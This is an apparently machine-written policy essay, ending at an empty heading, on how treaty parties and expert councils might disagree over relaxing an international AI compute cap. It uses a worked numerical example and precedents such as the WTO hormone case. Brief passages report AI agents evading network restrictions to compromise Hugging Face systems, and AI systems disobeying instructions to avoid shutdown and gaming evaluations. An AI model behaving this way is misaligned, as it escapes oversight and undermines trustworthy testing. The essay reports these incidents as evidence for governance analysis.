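# Why states and expert advisory bodies disagree about AI risk

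## Agreements to limit AI and the expert bodies that would advise them

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would be a treaty under which states restrict how powerful the AI systems built on their territory may become. Researchers have drafted such treaties since at least 2023. The drafts cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Under most of them, the limits would eventually be loosened, because AI could also bring large benefits, and someone would have to judge whether the danger had fallen far enough to do so.

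An obvious candidate is an expert body, a group of scientists whom the member states appoint to assess the risk for them. The states would still have views of their own. A government may worry more about unemployment than the scientists do, put up with more danger, know something it will not share, or want something other than safety. If it foresees that the scientists' verdict will often differ from its own, it may hesitate to join. (Lawyers call a state a party once a treaty binds it, and a signatory when it has signed but the treaty may not bind it yet.)

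### The harms in question

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly defines it as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Between May and July 2026, during cybersecurity training and tests at the company OpenAI, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel counts the episode among the clearest real-world warnings so far.

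Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use AI as a tool, such as fraud, cyberattacks or, at the extreme, making a biological weapon. Large-scale job loss means that AI takes over work across much of the economy faster than the workers it replaces can find other jobs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes misuse under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on the labour market under systemic risks. A treaty that addresses one of these harms may do little about the others.

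### Compute caps and relaxation conditions

Developers train AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. A compute cap limits the computing power that anyone may use for this. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a draft treaty based on such a limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers AI far beyond human ability likely to end in catastrophe, published a later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of AI research until development can continue without catastrophic risk.

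Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap on computing power set below the amounts in common use would not pause AI progress, since better training data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Limiting capabilities directly, for example by banning any system that can copy itself without human help, would track the danger more closely, but nobody has specified capability levels in a way that would withstand determined cheating. Finke therefore prefers a limit that the parties can verify, together with a rule for changing it.

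He calls that rule a relaxation condition. When the condition is met, the cap goes up, and he imagines a series of gradual increases. A large enough increase amounts to ending the agreement, and a condition that ends it outright is a termination condition.

The parties need such a rule mainly because the cap makes them give up part of the economic and scientific benefit of more powerful AI, and few would do so indefinitely for a danger that research might reduce. General treaty law helps little if the text has no rule. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, allows parties to end a treaty as its own provisions permit or if all of them consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw alone only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. One reluctant state could therefore keep a cap in force long after the others thought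 it pointless.

Older treaties offer little guidance on when to void an agreement to limit AI. Finke examined eight cases, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specifies criteria for voiding the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave before the goal is reached.

The condition for lifting a cap on AI could be a fixed date, which is easy to verify and has good precedent but takes no account of how dangerous AI is when the date arrives. It could also be a period without serious AI incidents. That is measurable too, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident, and a lack of incidents under the cap is weak evidence about what would happen without it. Finke gives his only "high" rating for accuracy to progress in preparedness, by which he means both research on making AI safe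 and society's ability to withstand its effects. Such progress is hard to establish beyond dispute, and companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of the condition regardless of its purpose. The parties might therefore ask experts to judge whether the condition has been met.

AI companies have begun to discuss a similar mechanism among themselves. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, a People Matters report from around the start of December 2026, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would shift as confidence in safety techniques grows. This would be a standard for developers and would create no obligations between states.

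### Two existing expert bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. At most two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

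Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he chose the Panel's first 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The Inquirer also reported that the United States objected to the Panel. The members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

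The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where it sees a need. Its mandate excludes military AI, which would leave a considerable gap in any advice it gave on a compute cap, since the models a cap restrains may have both military and civilian uses.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The preliminary report covers seven subject areas, including the economy, security and human rights, so the same 40 people deal with both job loss and loss of control. According to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that safeguards are failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. In the September brief on the Hugging Face incident, the Panel's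 members reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but recommended none of them. They also declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. A council that had to approve a higher cap could hardly avoid making an estimate of this kind.

The United Nations states that neither it nor the Panel's secretariat reviews or approves the Panel's findings. States still appoint the Panel's members through the Assembly, which may also decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate when it reviews the UN's Global Digital Compact, the wider agreement that the Panel came from.

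Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chairs this project too, so the two bodies are less independent of each other than their separate mandates suggest. More than 100 experts contributed. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to leave broader concerns to the UN Panel.

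Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union, nominated representatives to the Expert Advisory Panel for Bengio and colleagues' report. The United States, where the leading AI companies are, is not listed among them. The nominees gave only technical feedback on a draft. The writers had full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

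Both bodies inform governments but have no binding authority, so a state that thinks them alarmist or complacent can ignore them without legal consequences. The council in Finke's scenario would have a say over whether a legal limit stays in place. Neither of the two bodies has this, so their record is an uncertain guide to how governments would treat such a council.

### No binding limit so far

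As of early December 2026, no binding agreement limits frontier AI. The closest in legal form is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, but it sets no such limit. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, calls it the first binding international AI treaty. The article *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* notes exceptions for national security and defence. The convention also leaves out most research and development on systems not yet available for general use, which is the stage at which frontier training happens.

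Any cap would need the consent of China and the United States. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures without enforcement or verification, and says they are not arms control. In November the US Treasury Secretary said the two presidents had also reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included this understanding. The same article quotes President Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

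Multilateral talks have not gone much further. On 21 November, states agreed in Geneva to spend two more years on a possible accord about autonomous weapons but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

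One idea under discussion is close to Finke's. In September, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres welcomed the declaration and pointed to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene them when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would need someone to determine when a threshold had been crossed. So far it is only a suggestion. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the MIRI proposal in conference proceedings in July, they conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

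### Finke's argument

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, presented his paper at a workshop on AI governance in July 2026. One design he considers is a council of AI safety experts that meets regularly and must approve any relaxation of the cap. The council might estimate how likely unrestricted AI development is to cause catastrophic harm, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years or so, and compare that with the likelihood under the agreement. Presumably the agreement should end when the two likelihoods are close. Finke writes the reverse, that the agreement should end if it makes catastrophe substantially less likely, but this must be a slip.

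His objection to the design runs as follows:

1. A party may weigh risk factors differently from the council. Finke's example is the prospect of large-scale unemployment, weighed against more catastrophic harms such as rogue AI.
2. The parties together may be more or less conservative than the council in their assessment of AI risk.
3. States would perceive both possibilities as a limit on their sovereignty.
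4. States would therefore be less likely to enter the agreement.

The first two premises are easy to grant because they require only that disagreement be possible. The third is a claim about how governments perceive that possibility before they sign, and the fourth is a prediction about how they would respond. "Conservative" could mean either that the parties think a catastrophe is more probable than the council does, or that they accept less risk at the same probability.

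I would not treat the two kinds of disagreement as equal threats to sovereignty.

If all the parties think the council is too cautious, the Vienna Convention allows them to end the agreement by consent. A single party that disagrees with both the council and the other parties does not have this option, so it does lose freedom.

The argument also depends on the kind of agreement. Finke assumes a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO, while some states with much less, though not negligible, ability to build frontier AI may stay outside. No party could technically halt another's AI development, as it could if the parties held keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Penalties for a breach would be minor, and parties would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under these conditions, Finke thinks a small loss of sovereignty would be enough to make a party break the agreement.

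Some of his other assumptions count against the conclusion. He assumes that the signatories regard AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they hold similar beliefs about its economic benefits. He also assumes that states care less about sovereignty when they strongly believe in the danger, and cites the nuclear inspections that governments accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States this worried might well tolerate a council they sometimes disagreed with.

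Finke asserts the four steps in a few sentences and does not test them. He offers no survey of officials, negotiating record or example of a state that stayed out of a treaty because it expected to disagree with the experts. He also does not treat the drawback as disqualifying. He rates conditions based on preparedness "medium" for preserving sovereignty, the same as a fixed time limit. The design he recommends keeps a role for an expert organisation but lets the parties accept or reject its conditions.

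## Disagreement about facts, about weights and about caution

Finke's two reasons for disagreement between parties and the council cover three kinds of dispute. If the two sides differ over unemployment, they might disagree about how likely it is, which is a dispute about facts, or about how much it matters, which is a dispute about weights. If one side is more conservative, the dispute may again concern facts, or it may concern caution, meaning how low the chance of serious harm must be before someone accepts an activity. Better evidence could end a dispute about facts, but it could not settle how much weight a government should give a million lost jobs against a small chance of catastrophe.

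### A worked example

Suppose that a council or a government keeps a compute cap in place if

c × (p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …) > b

Here each p is the probability that lifting the cap leads to a particular harm, and each h is how bad the decision-maker considers that harm. The benefit of lifting the cap is b, in the same units as h. The caution factor, c, is 1 for someone who weighs expected harm and benefit equally, and higher for someone who would rather give up a benefit than run the risk. Strictly, p should be the increase in probability from lifting the cap, since some danger remains while the cap is in place. The rule also simplifies real decisions, because a government might refuse any chance of catastrophe above a fixed ceiling, whatever the benefit.

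A dispute about facts is then a dispute about the p's. (How many people would lose their jobs, and for how long, is also a factual question, but we assume everyone agrees on the answer.) A dispute about weights is about the size of one h relative to another, and a dispute about caution is about c.

Suppose now that everyone puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and of mass job loss at 40%, values lifting the cap at 20 units, and has a c of 1. The harm figures are invented, and real governments rarely put numbers on harms.

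| | Harm of catastrophe | Harm of mass job loss | Total at signing | Total after safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 1,000 | 5 | 22: keep | 3: lift |
| State A | 200 | 60 | 28: keep | 24.2: keep |
| State B | 200 | 5 | 6: lift | 2.2: lift |

The council's 22 units consist of 20 for catastrophe (2% of 1,000) and 2 for job loss (40% of 5). State A also wants the cap, but 24 of its 28 units come from job loss. The two would vote the same way at signing and might never notice that their reasons differed. State B counts catastrophe as State A does and job loss as the council does, and it would lift the cap at once.

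Safety research then cuts the probability of catastrophe to 0.1%. The council's total drops to 3, so it approves lifting the cap. State A's total is 24.2, so it refuses. It would refuse even if the research had removed the danger of catastrophe, since job loss alone adds 24 to its total. State A would agree only if the probability of mass job loss fell to about 33%. Parties that agree at signing can therefore disagree later, as they do here because the safety research succeeded.

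Someone who shares all of the council's weights can also reach State B's verdict. The total is 7 with the council's original figures but a 0.5% probability of catastrophe, and 11 with the original probabilities but a caution factor of 0.5. Both totals lead to "lift". At its usual caution, the council lifts the cap once the probability of catastrophe falls to 1.8%, but with a caution factor of 0.5 it would do so at 3.8%.

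The council could show its data to a government that believes the 0.5% figure, but it has no comparable way to persuade one that accepts the 2% figure and wants to go ahead anyway.

### Telling the three apart

Weights change the ranking of harms, while caution scales all harms by the same factor. In the council's original total, catastrophe contributes ten times as much as job loss, and halving the caution factor doesn't change that ratio. For State A, job loss contributes six times as much as catastrophe. A single verdict shows only whether the total is above or below 20, so it doesn't reveal these differences.

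Several decisions together can show whether two parties differ only in caution, because the more cautious party would never allow a system that the other refuses. Suppose a second system also has a benefit of 20 and carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, but threatens no jobs. The council puts the expected harm at 30 and refuses the system, while State A puts it at 6 and allows it. Yet after the safety research, State A refused and the council agreed. If the two differed only in caution, State A's totals would be the council's multiplied by a fixed number. That number would have to be below 0.7 to explain the second decision and above 6.6 to explain State A's refusal after the research, so caution alone cannot explain both.

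Votes are less useful for separating facts from weights, because p and h enter the rule only as a product. A government that puts catastrophe at 0.5% and its harm at 1,000 will vote exactly like one that puts it at 2% and its harm at 250. An observer can tell them apart only by asking for their probabilities or waiting for evidence that both accept. Strong evidence for the 2% figure would raise the first government's total from 7 to 22 and leave the second at 7. Caution is also hard to identify from votes, because halving c has the same effect as doubling b, so a state that looks reckless may instead expect more from AI.

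### Experts assess, governments decide

One could try to keep these disputes out of the council by giving it only the factual part of the work. The classic statement of this division is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. The US Congress asked for the study after bitter arguments about how federal agencies regulated possible causes of cancer, such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The Red Book defines risk assessment as using facts to determine how exposure to a hazard affects health, and risk management as choosing among policies on the basis of that assessment, engineering data, and social, economic and political concerns.

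In the example, scientists supply the probabilities (the p's) and describe the harms. Governments set the weights, the caution factor and the value of the benefit, and then reach a verdict.

Finke's council would do both jobs whenever it voted on a higher cap. Even the narrower task he mentions, comparing the likelihood of human extinction with and without the agreement, would not be purely factual. Comparing only extinction risk means giving unemployment zero weight, and someone must still decide how small the difference between the two likelihoods has to be.

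The National Research Council committee wanted a clear conceptual line between assessing risks and deciding how to manage them, but advised against moving risk assessment to a separate organisation. It thought that assessors and regulators needed to talk to each other, and that a separate body would be worse at giving regulators what they needed when they needed it. It compared agencies that separated the two activities to different degrees and found no clear advantage in any arrangement. The committee thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix. It also expected regulation to remain controversial even with much better assessments. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since written in its own history that it built the committee's principles into its practice.

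An international council on AI would be separate from every government it advised, which is the arrangement the committee warned against. However, the committee was thinking of agencies within one government. States that distrust one another's scientists have a reason, which those agencies lacked, to want a common body.

One treaty already applies this division to food. The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* lets each member state choose its own level of health protection, even one stricter than international standards. In exchange, Article 5.1 requires the state to base its measures on a risk assessment, and Article 2.2 forbids it to maintain them without sufficient scientific evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, a state may act provisionally on what it has, but must look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time. States must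 also avoid arbitrary differences between the levels of protection they choose in different situations, if these differences lead to discrimination or disguised trade barriers. Like the comparison of votes above, this last test relies on several decisions, because a single measure would not show whether a state's caution was genuine.

### The hormone dispute

The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO. The panel that first heard the case relied on the familiar division between risk assessment, which was a scientific examination of data, and risk management, which involved social value judgments. In its 1998 EC–Hormones decision, the WTO Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. It pointed out that the term "risk management" appears nowhere in the agreement, so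 the distinction had "no textual basis".

The Appellate Body nevertheless kept a version of the division. It said that states had an autonomous right to set their own level of protection, but that the right was not absolute because a risk assessment still had to reasonably support the measure. The assessment did not have to show a minimum size of risk or reflect the majority scientific view. A government could act in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists, especially if the risk threatened lives. The assessment could also consider how people behave outside the laboratory, including whether farmers misuse hormones. An assessment of AI would need the same latitude, since the danger depends partly on whether companies follow their own safety procedures.

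The Europeans lost even on these generous terms. Their general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer but had not examined residues in meat from treated cattle. The research that had examined them found hormone use safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. One scientist, Dr Lucier, disagreed and estimated the risk at between zero and one in a million, but he had not studied such residues himself. The Appellate Body found no risk assessment at all for one of the six hormones.

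This result fits the rule. A state may choose any caution factor, however large, but multiplying it by a p of zero still gives zero, so the state needs some evidence that p is above zero. The Appellate Body agreed that the uncertainty that always remains in science was not enough.

The dispute continued after the ruling. In July 1999 the United States and Canada suspended trade concessions worth US$116.8 million and C$11.3 million respectively, according to *WT/DS48*, the European Commission's summary of the Canadian case. USTR, the US trade representative's office, describes the American sanctions as 100 percent duties on a list of European products. The EU revised its ban in 2003 and claimed that the new version complied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*, the United States disputed that the EU had an adequate risk assessment and maintained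 that there was a worldwide scientific consensus that the meat was safe. In October 2008 a mixed ruling allowed the Americans to continue their sanctions and the Europeans to keep their ban. The Appellate Body could not complete its analysis and so made no finding on whether the revised ban complied, according to InforMEA, an online database of environmental law. The two sides negotiated a settlement in May 2009.

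The right to choose a level of protection meant that the parties no longer had to agree about how much risk was acceptable, but they still argued about what counted as an adequate assessment. Disguised protectionism does not obviously explain the dispute. The Appellate Body found that the ban was not a disguised restriction on trade, according to the University of Reading's account of the decision.

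The comparison with AI is limited because the food agreement puts the burden of evidence on states that want more protection than others, while a compute cap would mainly bind states that want less, such as State B. The agreement gives those states no equivalent right.

### Value judgments inside the assessment

The division of labour assumes that scientists can complete an assessment without deciding how much caution is right. The main objection to this is the argument from inductive risk, which Richard Rudner made in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a toxic ingredient in a drug is below a lethal amount than that a batch of belt buckles has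 no defects. On this view, a council that declared a method of controlling AI reliable would be making a value judgment as part of its scientific work.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave decisions to others. He argued that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and that an error may be much more serious in some than in others, so no single standard of acceptance could suit them all. His reply fits an expert body that serves many states. The council in the example could give the 2% figure to both State A and State B, and each could apply its own weights.

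Rudner had anticipated this argument and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about that degree, which seems right.

Heather Douglas raises a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same liver slides from a rat study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours risks overstating the danger and causing needless regulation, while leaving them out risks understating it. Scientists have to make such choices before they have any probability to report, so they cannot avoid the choices by reporting a probability.

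The Red Book had conceded much of this 17 years earlier. It noted that an assessor may see a choice as scientific judgment while an official sees it as a decision about values. It cited three mathematical models' estimates of how much of one nitrosamine, a cancer-causing chemical, would produce cancer in one rat in a million. The estimates were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. The highest is 90 times the lowest, and a regulator given only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on the model. Converting doses from animals to humans could change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

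Assessors of AI risk face the same kind of choice. For example, they have to decide how much weight to give the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during training and tests, as evidence about AI systems in ordinary use. A cautious assessor will probably give it more weight.

Hidden caution can also lead a government to count caution twice. Suppose the council's best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 1%, but it reports 2% to be on the safe side. A government with a caution factor of 2 then doubles the danger again, treating it as four times as large as the best estimate alone implies. It might have chosen differently had it known that the reported figure already included caution.

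The Red Book committee proposed written guidelines that would fix such choices in advance, with exceptions when the evidence in a particular case justified them. It also asked assessors to state the basis of each choice. An expert body on AI could go further and report its estimate under each plausible assumption. Some value judgments would remain in the assessment, but governments could see where they were and how much they mattered. I think the inductive-risk argument shows that assessment cannot be free of values, but does little to weaken the case for dividing the work.

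### Why the UN Panel recommends no policy

The UN's scientific panel on AI applies the division strictly. When its co-chairs presented the preliminary report, a journalist asked why they had not recommended an international body to examine AI models before release. Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations were not their role. According to the UN's speech-recognition transcript, he distinguished truth from preferences, such as values and wishes, and said that mixing the two distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a partial example. Policy decisions belong to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate UN forum where the member states meet. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies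 because doing so would politicise the Panel's evidence.

Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said the restriction makes the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. That is plausible, because State A and State B could both accept a report that did not address their weights.

But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has not followed Jeffrey's recommendation, since it has declined to put a probability on a severe loss of control. It also decides which findings to include, and here Rudner's argument applies. Ressa explained that "the most contested findings demand the most evidence and the most negotiation", and that the report contains the minimum on which all 40 members agree. This standard guards against false alarms but leaves out some dangers that may be real. Adopting it is a judgment about caution, though it may well be the right one for a new body that needs governments'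 trust. The standard is also in tension with the Panel's mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

In practice the co-chairs did not entirely avoid making recommendations. Ressa said at the same briefing that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the design of systems that persuade and manipulate people, instead of individual pieces of content. She presented this as the report's strongest "directional claim", but most listeners would call it a recommendation.

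Another journalist objected that the IPCC had spent years describing climate science without telling governments what to do, and that this had not worked. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to seek agreement on policy, and that many scientists, including himself and Ressa, take part in policy debates outside the Panel.

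## Different weights on job loss, loss of control and other harms

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which Bengio had referred questions of policy, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the six months before, its organisers asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups what it should cover. The answers give some idea of whether governments rank AI's problems in the same order as the other respondents.

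### Capacity first or safety first

The organisers of the UN Global Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

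This is weaker support than it seems for Finke's first premise, that parties may weigh risks differently from the experts, because the organisers did not ask about weights. The submission from the OECD (2026), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, reproduces the questions. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes, and neither job loss nor loss of control was among them. Someone worried about unemployment would probably have ticked "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI", which the OECD thought would capture most potential issues. Someone worried about loss of control could have ticked "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but so could someone worried about chatbots that give bad medical advice.

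A tick also doesn't measure how much weight a respondent gives a theme. State A and the council in the worked example would each have ticked both themes, despite weighting them very differently. ITU gives the order of the themes but not the counts, so safety may have been a close or a distant second among governments.

The answers may also depend on what each respondent could do, because the organisers asked for "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". The OECD said its selection reflected what it could contribute. A small state can train its own civil servants but can do little about a runaway AI system in California, so it might sensibly choose capacity-building even if it considers the runaway system the greater danger.

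It is also unclear whether the other groups think like scientists. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society organisations made the most submissions, and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. The result may therefore show mainly that governments and campaigners differ. Many of those governments would also have little say over the cap in Finke's scenario, which binds China and the members of NATO.

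Concerns about capacity and safety also overlap. In September 2026 Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, told a UN meeting that most states cannot assess a frontier model and will not be able to for years. "Inclusion without capacity is ceremonial," he said, according to KT Press' *AI Governance Cannot Be Inclusive Without Countries That Do Not Build AI* (2026). He offered Rwanda's AI agency as a regional host for shared testing. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, likewise wanted African countries to have enough expertise to make meaningful choices about the systems they use. Both men might well have chosen capacity-building on a questionnaire, partly for safety reasons.

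Governments can differ from civil society groups in their own countries as much as from foreign experts, so the disagreement is not only between rich and poor countries. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, described capacity-building as key in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). The Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked first for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI that everyone treats as unacceptable, in its *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

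### Safety as a reason to deny access

Developing countries have had a particular reason to distrust talk of safety. Renata Dwan, a senior fellow at the UN Foundation, helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. In late 2026 she said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that civil society groups and many Western states had at first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue. Developing countries, whose progress had slowed after the financial crisis and again during the pandemic, wanted to discuss access and economic development.

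When safety came up in the Compact negotiations, some of these countries suspected it was a pretext for keeping the technology from them. According to Dwan, they wondered whether it would become another nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other parties to acquire them. She now sees a growing consensus that governments need to talk about AI safety and risk management, but stresses that this consensus is very new.

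Dwan's account is one negotiator's recollection, but events in 2026 gave the suspicion some basis. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) describes how the US government used export controls to suspend a leading model from Anthropic, which took it offline for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department authorised its release to about a hundred institutions, all American. European officials complained publicly about depending on decisions made in Washington. Accascina argues for a UN inspection agency, so he has a reason to stress the episode, but a government without its own models could easily draw the same lesson from it.

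A uniform compute cap near the frontier would instead restrain the leading countries first, and other countries could catch up to it. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The suspicion would be better founded if the council later relaxed the cap for only some countries.

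Much of what developing countries hope to gain from AI may not depend on more powerful models. The World Bank said in August that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly closed gaps in power supply, connectivity and skills, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). A cap on training more powerful models would not stop them from closing those gaps. The International Monetary Fund's estimate was far more modest, with AI adding about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years. A government that accepts the World Bank's estimate will expect to lose more from any delay than one that accepts the Fund's. The two governments disagree about facts, even if the first seems simply to care more about growth.

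### Jobs and control in the Panel's report

The United Nations Panel's preliminary report is the nearest thing to a statement of priorities from an expert body on AI that serves all states. Its language on control is urgent. The Panel writes that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can recognise when they are being tested and produce misleading results, which weakens the evaluations that a council would rely on. The Panel also describes a feedback loop in which developers use AI to write most of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. The Panel concludes that agentic AI "demands action".

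The Panel is much more guarded about jobs. It prefers to discuss changes in tasks, new kinds of work and job quality, and advises against treating the subject as simple displacement. It notes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. It also warns of "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and says the problem is acute when employers attribute layoffs to AI. Its chapter on the economy ends by listing mechanisms that may deserve deeper study.

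The Panel's difference in tone between loss of control and job loss may only reflect the evidence, though it could also mean that the Panel gives loss of control more weight. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15% relative to a comparison group, which can happen even while total employment grows. Danish data showed effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

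Forecasts for the whole economy are even further apart. Cautious estimates are that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while intermediate estimates are that national income will be 5% to 7% higher. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply. Workers' share of income drops from around 60% towards zero once AI does more than about 80% of tasks.

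This last scenario would be a much greater harm than temporary unemployment. The worked example gave each decision-maker a single figure for job loss, but two people who use the phrase may be picturing different events. A minister picturing a collapse in wages will seem to give job loss much more weight than a scientist picturing a difficult decade for young programmers. They might agree once each had described the harm. A council could prevent some of these false disagreements by assessing mild and severe job loss separately.

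Readers also disagree about how the Panel balanced opportunities and risks. Participants at an event held by the Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology sector, thought the report led with opportunities and lacked language on risks and biases in particular contexts. But participants in a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, welcomed that the report had widened the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to include safety and security.

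### Asking about weights directly

A survey could test Finke's premise better than a consultation could, but it would have to separate how much weight people give each harm from what they expect to happen. The Panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) made forecasts about the American economy. The economists' median forecast for 2030 was productivity growth of 1.2% a year, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement among the experts remained when they all assumed the same rate of AI progress. They differed mainly over how labour markets would absorb the technology.

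A council and its member states could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about what will happen to jobs. That disagreement would be about facts, and the forecasts do not measure how much each participant minded unemployment.

To find out, a researcher could fix the probabilities and ask each side how large an increase in the chance of mass job loss it would accept to cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. With the figures from the worked example, the council would accept an increase of up to 20 percentage points. State A would accept only a third of a percentage point, because it considers catastrophe one fifth as bad as the council does and job loss twelve times as bad. The answers don't depend on how likely either one thinks the two harms are.

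Negotiators might answer strategically or refuse to answer. Still, asking officials and council candidates a few such questions before the treaty enters into force would reveal more than a ranking of themes.

### Why governments weigh harms differently

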